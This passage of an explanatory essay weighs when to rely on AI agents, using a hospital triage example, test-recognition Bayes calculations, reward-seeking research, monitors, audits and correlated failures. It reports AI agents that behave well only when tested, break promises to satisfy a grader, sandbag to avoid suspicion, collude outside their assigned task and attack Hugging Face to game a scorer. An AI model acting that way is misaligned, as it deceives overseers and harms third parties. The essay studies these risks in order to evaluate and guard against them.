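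The same is true of a much better agent. Suppose the hospital agent is right about 99% of patients with sharp images, who make up 80% of the list, and 74% of patients with blurred ones. Its overall accuracy is 94%, just below the 95% threshold, so relying on it for every patient without checks loses an average of 10 points per patient. But if the doctor can see which images are blurred, she can rely on the agent for the sharp ones and rank the others by hand. That gains an average of 40 points per sharp image, or 32 per patient across the whole list. The agent is equally accurate in both cases, and the difference comes from the doctor knowing where it is more likely to be wrong.

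### How people decide whether to check

People don't seem very good at telling an AI's good answers from its bad ones. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual multiple-choice questions, such as which animal was the first non-primate to recognise itself in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

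Participants still relied on the chatbot too much or too little, although all of them could check its answers. Some never checked, while others checked regardless of the question, in some cases because they wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for a chatbot. Whether people checked depended mainly on their existing views of chatbots, such as how much they trusted them, rather than on the particular answer. Under the earlier rule, people should check where errors are most likely or most harmful, so neither habit is a good policy.

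The chatbot was warm in half of the design and neutral in the other half, and people agreed with its wrong answers more often when it was warm. Consulting another AI source predicted more accurate answers, but ordinary web search did not. This doesn't prove that asking another AI is the better check, because people chose their own sources and those who asked another AI may have differed in other ways.

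The participants had little reason to check, however, because they received £0.10 for each question they answered, apparently whether or not the answer was right. When L is close to zero, checking isn't worth a minute, even if the chatbot is wrong half the time. Some of the people who never checked may therefore have been rational. Yazan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Kaiser and colleagues in which people who used ChatGPT for a search task visited fewer websites than people who used Google but did no worse.

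Agents that act also raise the question of when the check takes place. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks: finding a payment deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internships, planning a schedule, and checking that an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several scales.

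Students trusted the agent least with the email (3.10) and most wanted it to ask before acting there (4.65). They didn't react the same way to the assignment, though its stakes were higher. Pochampally and colleagues suggest this is because an email can't be taken back and other people see it. Students also felt what the researchers call delegation regret: they regretted letting the agent act when it hadn't shown them what it was about to do, even when they rated the result a success.

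The checking rule helps explain why the students wanted to approve the email first. The rule assumes that an error does no harm once somebody catches it. That holds for a wrong deadline, which a student can correct before paying, but not for an email that the professor has already read. If an action can't be undone, only a check beforehand helps, so an agent that acts without a preview in effect reduces d to zero. Delegation regret also suggests that people have a contract in mind about both what the agent may do without asking and how well it should do it. With 20 students and a single email task, the study can't establish that visibility and irreversibility are the cause, but the explanation is plausible.

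Larger surveys find a similar reluctance to let agents act unchecked. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that the research firm Conjointly asked 1,442 Australian adults which of ten tasks they would let an agent do without checking first. Half chose none. A quarter would let an agent add items to a shopping list, 8% would let it book flights or holidays, and 7% would let it make a purchase. Among 1,385 Americans, 40% chose none.

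The order of the tasks fits the rule, since booking the wrong flight costs more than buying an unwanted tin of beans. It is harder to say whether the overall level of caution is rational. Most respondents probably had little experience of such agents, and someone who can't estimate p has good reason to ask for a check. People may also act differently from their survey answers once an agent has booked a few restaurants correctly.

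### Whether expected value leaves out trust

Many philosophers would say that none of this is about trust. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, reports the familiar objection that if trust is defined by a threshold of probability, a system can pass the threshold while people merely rely on it. Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, argues that trust has a specific function that is absent between people and AI.

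The formula p > L ÷ (G + L) is meant only to determine when it is rational to rely on an agent, and a doctor can use it whichever account of trust she accepts. The objection is convincing against using the formula to define trust, because it applies equally well to relying on an umbrella.

A more serious worry is that the calculation might omit something that ought to affect the doctor's decision. If the hospital counts only its own patients' losses, the agent that exaggerates symptoms will score very well, because the patients it delays are at another hospital. The remedy is to count their losses too, but the formula doesn't require this. The doctor has to decide on moral grounds whose gains and losses to include before she can use the formula to work out what follows from them. Some wrongs are also hard to express as a score. A patient may reasonably object to a lie on her form even if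 it got her scanned sooner.

A person can calculate whether to rely on an agent and still trust it in Nguyen's sense, which is to stop asking. A doctor who worked out the expected value of every ranking would never stop asking, but she can save time by doing the calculation once for a whole class of patients. If she finds that checks aren't worthwhile, she has a good reason to stop thinking about the matter until something changes. She can then trust the agent, and the calculation explains why it is rational for her to do so.

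### People who have no choice

The rule requires comparing reliance with an alternative, which many people affected by AI systems don't have. A patient who arrives unconscious at the only hospital in the area doesn't choose to rely on its agent. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with loans when they describe applicants as trusting a credit-scoring system only "if they have a choice" about its use. The question in such cases is whether somebody else acts rightly in making people rely on the system, since it makes little sense to ask whether people without a choice rely on it rationally.

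The hospital's calculation may not settle this, because gains and losses can fall on different people. Suppose a correct ranking gains 50 points, with 45 going to the hospital in saved time and 5 to the patient, who gets a scan a little sooner. The patient bears the whole 950-point loss from a wrong ranking, and the hospital pays for any checks. With an agent that is right 99% of the time, the average results are as follows.

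| | Hospital | Patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely without checking | 44.55 | −4.55 | 40 |
| Rely and check | 34.55 | 4 | 38.55 |

The total benefit is higher without checks, so a hospital that considered only the total would stop checking. But the patient would be better off with a checked agent than if staff ranked her by hand, and worse off with an unchecked one. If she had a choice, she would rationally refuse to rely on the unchecked agent. The hospital could reply that it spends the saved time on patients, including her, but it ought to show this, since she can't go elsewhere if it isn't true.

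Patients in this position usually can't assess the agent either. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* suggests they may rely on a formal sign, such as approval from a medicines regulator after suitable randomised trials. Approval gives them a reason to be confident in the agent, but it doesn't give them an alternative if they aren't.

Appeals to the public to trust medical AI seem largely irrelevant here. In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues criticise public bodies and technology companies for trying to cure a "public trust deficit", and argue that trust is at best an ineffective basis for the relationship between the public and this technology. A patient who comes to trust the agent still has a 1% chance of a wrong ranking, and she would gain more from a hospital that gave up 10 points to check it.

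## What counts as evidence that an agent is trustworthy

To decide how often to check its agent, the hospital has to estimate how often the agent is wrong. The obvious evidence is the agent's record. Suppose staff try the agent on 300 cases and it handles every one correctly.

### What a clean record supports

If an agent fails in a share f of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is

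(1 − f)ⁿ

If an agent fails 1% of the time, the chance of 300 clean trials is about 4.9%, and it is smaller at any higher failure rate. So 300 clean trials put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. In general, n clean trials give an upper bound of about 3/n. This comes from setting the chance of n clean trials, (1 − f)^n, equal to 0.05 and solving for the failure rate f, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

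The bound falls slowly as trials without a failure accumulate. The fatal error described in the last section happened once in 10,000 rankings. To rule out errors more frequent than that, the hospital would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take 500 days at 60 patients a day. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The bound means that an agent that fails at least 1% of the time would have been unlikely to complete 300 trials without a failure. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the agent fails less often than that, because that probability also depends on what was known about the agent before the trials. After 300 clean trials, a hospital that has had several bad agents from the same vendor should worry more than one whose vendor has a good reputation.

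The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble ordinary use. If the 300 scans came from 30 patients with ten scans each, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which support a bound of only about 10%. If 15 of 300 patients had chest pain, the bound for patients with chest pain, the group at risk from the fatal error, is about 18%.

The hospital can deal with these problems by choosing its cases better. It is harder to be sure that the agent behaves in a trial as it would on the ward.

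### Agents that recognise tests

Unlike a thermometer, an agent may behave differently when it is being tested. For example, it might notice that the patients' names look invented, conclude that this is a trial, and take more care than usual.

Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is test-dependent, meaning that it behaves well only when it takes itself to be in a test. Otherwise it behaves well everywhere. If c is the chance that a test-dependent agent passes a single test, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the agent is test-dependent after n clean tests:

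0.1 × cⁿ ÷ (0.1 × cⁿ + 0.9)

If test-dependent agents always recognise tests, c is 1 and the probability that an agent is test-dependent stays at 10% however many tests it passes. Now suppose a test-dependent agent fails to recognise one test in ten, and misbehaves in half of those. Then c = 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and its chance of passing 20 tests is about 0.36. After an agent passes 20 tests, the probability that it is test-dependent falls to 0.036 ÷ 0.936, or about 3.8%.

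| Clean tests | Recognises every test | Misses 1 test in 100 | Misses 1 test in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 10% | 9.1% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 10% | 6.3% | 0.07% |
| 300 | 10% | 2.4% | almost 0 |

Only tests that the agent fails to recognise make a difference. Five tests it could not recognise would lower the probability to about 0.3%, which is lower than 300 tests would bring it if the agent failed to recognise one in 100.

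The 3/n bound can therefore be badly wrong. If the agent recognises every test, 300 clean trials still leave a 10% chance that it will misbehave in half of its real cases. This possibility alone gives an expected failure rate of 5%, which is enough to bring the agent down to the threshold for relying on it unchecked.

Good behaviour is evidence of trustworthiness only if it would have been less likely from an agent that behaved well for the wrong reason. A hospital that uses an agent to fill in forms should therefore look for situations in which the two kinds of agent would act differently. It could, for instance, pick forms at random from last month's ordinary work and compare them with patients' notes. If the agent learns that any form might be picked, it may fill them all in honestly only because it expects to be checked. That would protect patients, but only while the agent expected checks.

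### Doing the right thing for the wrong reason

The 10% was an invented figure. To replace it with a better one, the hospital would need to know how often training produces agents like this.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, starts from models that did the right thing for the wrong reason. One was a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of recognising the disease. The study focuses on models that aim to score well with the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

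As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows its developers' intentions. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed by training two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy was taught that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other was taught the reverse. In one test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found it couldn't finish its task without that tool.

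The experiment used early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

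When the models believed that honesty would be rewarded, the late version broke its promise 9% of the time and the early version 24%. Anyone who tested them only under that condition would have preferred the late version, even though it was much more dangerous if it came to believe something else about the grader.

Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training because capable models may see through a preference stated in a prompt. When the prompt described a conflict between what the grader and the user wanted, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote the code the way the user wanted. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. In both cases, a tester who looked only at the code would have thought the model respected its user.

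The results may not apply to the models people use, because OpenAI gives those safety training. The invented documents also seem to have made honesty more prominent in general, since the early version broke its promise less often than usual after learning from either set. The effect also may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect.

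If some training runs produce reward-seeking and others don't, it would help to know why. Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose a mathematical framework for this in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning (training by reward). It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis.

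An agent trained only to find shadows on lungs can score well by looking for shadows. If a vendor instead trains it on a thousand different tasks, looking for shadows helps with one of them, while working out what the grader wants helps with all of them. So the training that makes an agent useful for many jobs may also make its good behaviour harder to interpret.

An agent can also pick up a wrong goal without thinking about graders. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on over 100 sequences of tasks and watched them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that the features that stood out in training tended to drive what the agents pursued elsewhere. Testing the hospital agent on familiar cases wouldn't reveal such a goal either, even if the agent didn't know it was being tested.

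### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on cybersecurity tasks to measure their skill. Some of the tasks were impossible because of an oversight by the people who wrote them. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

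The agents were competent. They divided up the work, shared what they learned, and achieved things none could have done alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. According to METR, many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

The agents seem to have mainly been trying to find out how an automated scorer would judge them, so that they could get a passing score on tasks they couldn't do. They believed the scorer would check whether they had reached the answer in the intended way, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, adds in a summary with the same title that the agents looked for ways to alter the records of what they had done, but only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

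This was an extreme case of something more common. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) had already concluded that models that cheated in its evaluations knew they were going against users' intentions. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as playing down problems in their own work.

The earlier calculation assumed that an agent behaves better when it thinks somebody is testing it, but in this incident the agents behaved worse because they expected a score. The hospital could cause something similar if it told its agent to get every urgent patient scanned by noon on a day with too few slots. An honest agent would report that it couldn't be done, while one that mainly pursued its target might exaggerate symptoms or cancel another patient's booking. The hospital should therefore include impossible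 tasks in its trials, because agents that behave alike on possible tasks may behave differently on impossible ones.

Evaluations that ask agents to break into software may bring out this behaviour more than hospital work would. The agents also didn't all act alike. Readers discussing the investigation on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, noticed that one agent called the attack malicious and decided not to take part.

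The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate what motives lay behind the most serious ones and how training produced those motives. For a hospital choosing an agent, the answers would be more useful than another few hundred clean trials because they directly address why an agent behaves as it does.

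### Formal proof

A proof can cover every case at once, including the cases in which an agent thinks nobody is watching. In 2020 the computer scientist Jeannette Wing set out how proof might support trust in AI, in a paper called *Trustworthy AI*, the title that Kelp and Simion later used. Companies such as Intel and Amazon already used proofs to check hardware and software. The traditional aim is to show that

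E, M ⊨ P

which means that a system M, working in an environment E, has the property P. For example, M might be a program that several users share, and P that it never gets stuck with each user waiting for another.

Wing saw that proofs about AI need another term, D, for the data. A proof about a model that learns from data has to assume something about the unseen cases the model will be used on. If the hospital assumes that next winter's patients will resemble last winter's, it is assuming much of what it wanted to prove. Wing suggested checking such assumptions separately with statistical tools, or starting from an assumption simple enough for people to inspect.

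The hospital may do better to prove a property of the software around the agent. For example, it could design the booking system so that no confirmed booking disappears without the ward's approval, and prove that this always holds. The proof wouldn't depend on the agent's motives, so it would hold even for an agent that behaves differently when it is being tested.

But a proof covers only the property somebody has stated. "No booking disappears without approval" is easy to write in logic, while "no form exaggerates a patient's symptoms" is not. Wing warned that verification can't go beyond what people can formalise, and that they might never be able to formalise ethical properties.

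A proof is also only as good as its description of the environment. If the proof about bookings assumes that only ward staff can give approval, it does not apply to an agent that finds a way to give approval itself. OpenAI's agents communicated through a system not intended for that purpose, which suggests that such assumptions are most likely to fail with the most capable agents. Mirsky and colleagues similarly argue that formal guarantees in general may fail when an agent misreads an instruction or a tool has an unexpected effect.

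### Inside the model

Two agents that behave identically in every test may still differ internally. If one represents the situation as a test and uses that representation to decide what to do, researchers might be able to detect this in its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs.

Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored activations in a sample of training episodes for its model Claude Opus 4.8 and found awareness of the grader in about 5% of them. Anthropic reported that a later model, Fable 5, increasingly kept track of whether its environment could be exploited for reward, and that this could affect what it did.

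Awareness of a grader isn't a fault in itself. A medical student knows when she is sitting an exam, and may treat patients just as carefully afterwards. The hospital needs to know whether the awareness changes the agent's behaviour, and a monitor that only detects the awareness can't establish that.

Still, a fairly poor monitor could provide more evidence than any number of tests that the agent recognises. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm for 80% of test-dependent agents and 10% of others. If it raises no alarm for the hospital's agent, the probability of test-dependence falls from 10% to 0.02 ÷ 0.83, or about 2.4%. If it raises one, the probability rises to about 47%. An alarm would be a good reason to keep the agent away from bookings, though it wouldn't prove that the agent is test-dependent.

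The 80% and the 10% are hard to know. Researchers can build models with a known disposition and see whether a method detects it. Højmark and colleagues tested their own behavioural method this way, by training three models to please users, graders and OpenAI's leaders respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. But a disposition that researchers deliberately train into a model may be easier to detect than one that arises unintentionally in training.

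### Outside audits

Few hospitals could examine a model's internals or even design good tests, so most will have to depend on auditors. An auditor's approval is evidence of trustworthiness only if the auditor would have found and reported a serious problem.

METR's investigation shows how hard it can be to find evidence about an agent's trustworthiness. Three people spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. They had about 1,300 extremely long records of agents' actions and reasoning, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. They couldn't question the model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

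OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt notes that the agents had used unapproved message boards in training since May, and that the agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

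The investigators' freedom to report what they found is more debatable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in the editing, though it stands by its conclusions. Some LessWrong readers concluded that such a report should not be called independent.

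That seems too harsh. The report was embarrassing for OpenAI, and a company with some control over a report is unlikely to use it to make itself look worse. Readers can put considerable trust in the report's damaging findings, but they should be much more careful about treating what it leaves out as good news. For a hospital, this means a narrow audit is more useful for finding out that an agent is bad than for certifying that it is good.

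Developers increasingly use AI models as auditors. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes how such an auditor questions another model across many scenarios to bring out hidden behaviour. Existing auditors often create unrealistic scenarios, which a capable model could presumably recognise. Earlier research also found that these auditors largely fail against models trained to resist them.

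When Rosu and Wang rewarded an automated auditor for alarming findings, it learned to make them up. When they rewarded it for correctly identifying whether a model had a hidden behaviour, it announced conclusions it hadn't established. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations, and by including many models with no hidden behaviour so that the auditor would learn not to raise false alarms. A hospital that receives an automated audit should therefore ask how often the auditor reports faults in models that have none, as well as how often it misses real ones.

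### Incentives

A vendor that will suffer if its agent harms patients has a reason to make the agent safe. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the vendor is to be found out. Suppose it discovers a fault that would cost £10 million to fix, and it would have to pay £50 million if the fault came to light. If the chance of discovery is 10%, hiding the fault costs £5 million on average, which is less than fixing it. At 30%, hiding it costs £15 million on average, so fixing it is cheaper.

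The vendor's incentives are therefore good evidence only where audits and records are likely to expose faults, so they can't replace audits and records. Even then, they show only that the vendor wants a safe agent, and it may have failed to build one. Incentives can also reward the wrong thing. If hospitals choose agents by their scores on a well-known test, vendors will try to raise those scores and may end up training agents that do well only on the test.

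Some researchers want agents themselves to respond to incentives. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) discuss agents that must account for their actions to someone who can question and penalise them. They expect a rational agent to put more effort into the goals it is accountable for, to avoid sanctions, and hope agents would also learn from the exchange. For instance, the ward could ask the hospital agent why it cancelled a scan and require it to follow a different procedure next time.

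The learning would be useful whatever the agent's motives. The motive of avoiding sanctions is more worrying, because an agent that behaves well only to avoid them has no reason to do so when it expects to escape them. Sanctions give the doctor a reason to rely on such an agent where the ward can see what it does, but little reason elsewhere.

### What the agent says about itself

The hospital would gain no evidence of trustworthiness by asking the agent whether it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A trustworthy agent would say yes, and a test-dependent one would be equally likely to say yes because it would probably take the question for a test.

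An admission is more informative, because an agent trying to pass has no obvious reason to make one. But it isn't proof, since a model that tends to agree with people may admit to something it doesn't do if the question suggests it does.

What a model writes during a task can be better evidence of its trustworthiness than its answers to questions about itself. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that had obtained the correct answers to a task without permission. The model deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Only this reasoning revealed what it had done, because the solution itself would have passed for honest work.

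An agent's reasoning can leave out what produced an action, so the absence of a motive from the reasoning is weak evidence that the agent lacked it. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 discussed graders in their reasoning in 30% to 32% of cases, but acted to satisfy them in 39% to 42%. Someone who relied on the reasoning alone would have missed a fair number of these cases.

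### Updates

All this evidence concerns a particular version of an agent. When the vendor updates the agent, the hospital is in some respects trusting a new one on the old one's record. A nurse's colleagues can expect his honesty to survive a training course, but further training can change the qualities for which people trusted an agent. The early and late versions of o3 came from a single training run, and the late one was far more willing to break a promise when it expected to benefit.

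An agent's record from before an update is still useful evidence, because most updates probably leave most abilities unchanged. Suppose 5% of updates introduce a fault that makes the agent fail in 4% of cases. An agent with 3,000 clean trials had an upper bound of about 0.1% on its failure rate, but after an update, the possible fault adds 0.2 percentage points to its expected failure rate. After 41 clean trials of the new version, the chance of this fault falls below 1%. It is therefore reasonable to ask for a short trial after each update instead of another 3,000.

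This works only for faults that show up in trials. If an update made the agent better at recognising tests, the new version would pass the 41 trials more easily than the old one. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gives a related reason for putting less emphasis on evaluations, which "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Apollo has turned to studying how training shapes motives, in the hope of predicting how later models will behave.

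The old evidence can also become inadequate when people change how they use the agent, even if the agent stays the same. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares a programmer who reads an agent's code correction before accepting it with one who lets the agent install the same correction unread. The first programmer mainly needs evidence that the agent is usually right, while the second also needs evidence about how bad its mistakes are and whether anybody would notice them. The hospital is like the second programmer if doctors stop looking at the list before the agent books the scans.

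### Copies that fail together

A hospital with weak evidence about one agent can have a second agent check its work, but this helps much less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. If each agent misses 5% of urgent patients, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 0.25% of those patients. But a copy of the first agent will tend to miss the same patients. Suppose 4% of urgent patients have a kind of scan that neither copy can read, and the copies' other mistakes are independent. Then adding the second copy only reduces the share of urgent patients missed from 5% to about 4%.

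A different agent can be a better checker even if it reads scans less accurately. If the first agent misses 5% of urgent patients and the second independently misses 8%, both will miss only 0.4%. But two vendors may have trained their agents on the same public scans, so the hospital should compare the agents' actual mistakes before assuming that they are independent.

METR's investigators faced this problem too. According to the discussion on LessWrong, they analysed the records mostly with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been a minor participant in the attack. In one case, an analysing agent failed to make clear that another agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysing agent to review this, and it suggested that the first might have been too critical. METR found no evidence that either did this on purpose, but similar models may excuse similar behaviour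 unintentionally.

Agents can also pass a mistake along a chain. Pranav V and colleagues compare this to an old worry about compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's code into something a computer can run. Anyone who runs the finished program depends on a compiler they have probably never inspected. In the hospital, one agent might wrongly record that a scan shows no shadow, a second might then give the patient low priority, and a third might give her slot to somebody else. The doctor then sees three agents that agree, but only one has looked at the scan.

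Shared faults can also cause many mistakes at once. If 100 hospitals each rank 60 patients a day, using separate nurses who make mistakes 1% of the time, there will be about 60 mistakes a day, spread across the country. Copies of one agent could average the same number of mistakes but make almost all of them on the morning when a new type of scanner sends them images they can't read. Up to 6,000 patients might then be in the wrong order at once, and a hospital that turned to its neighbours for help would find that they had the same problem.
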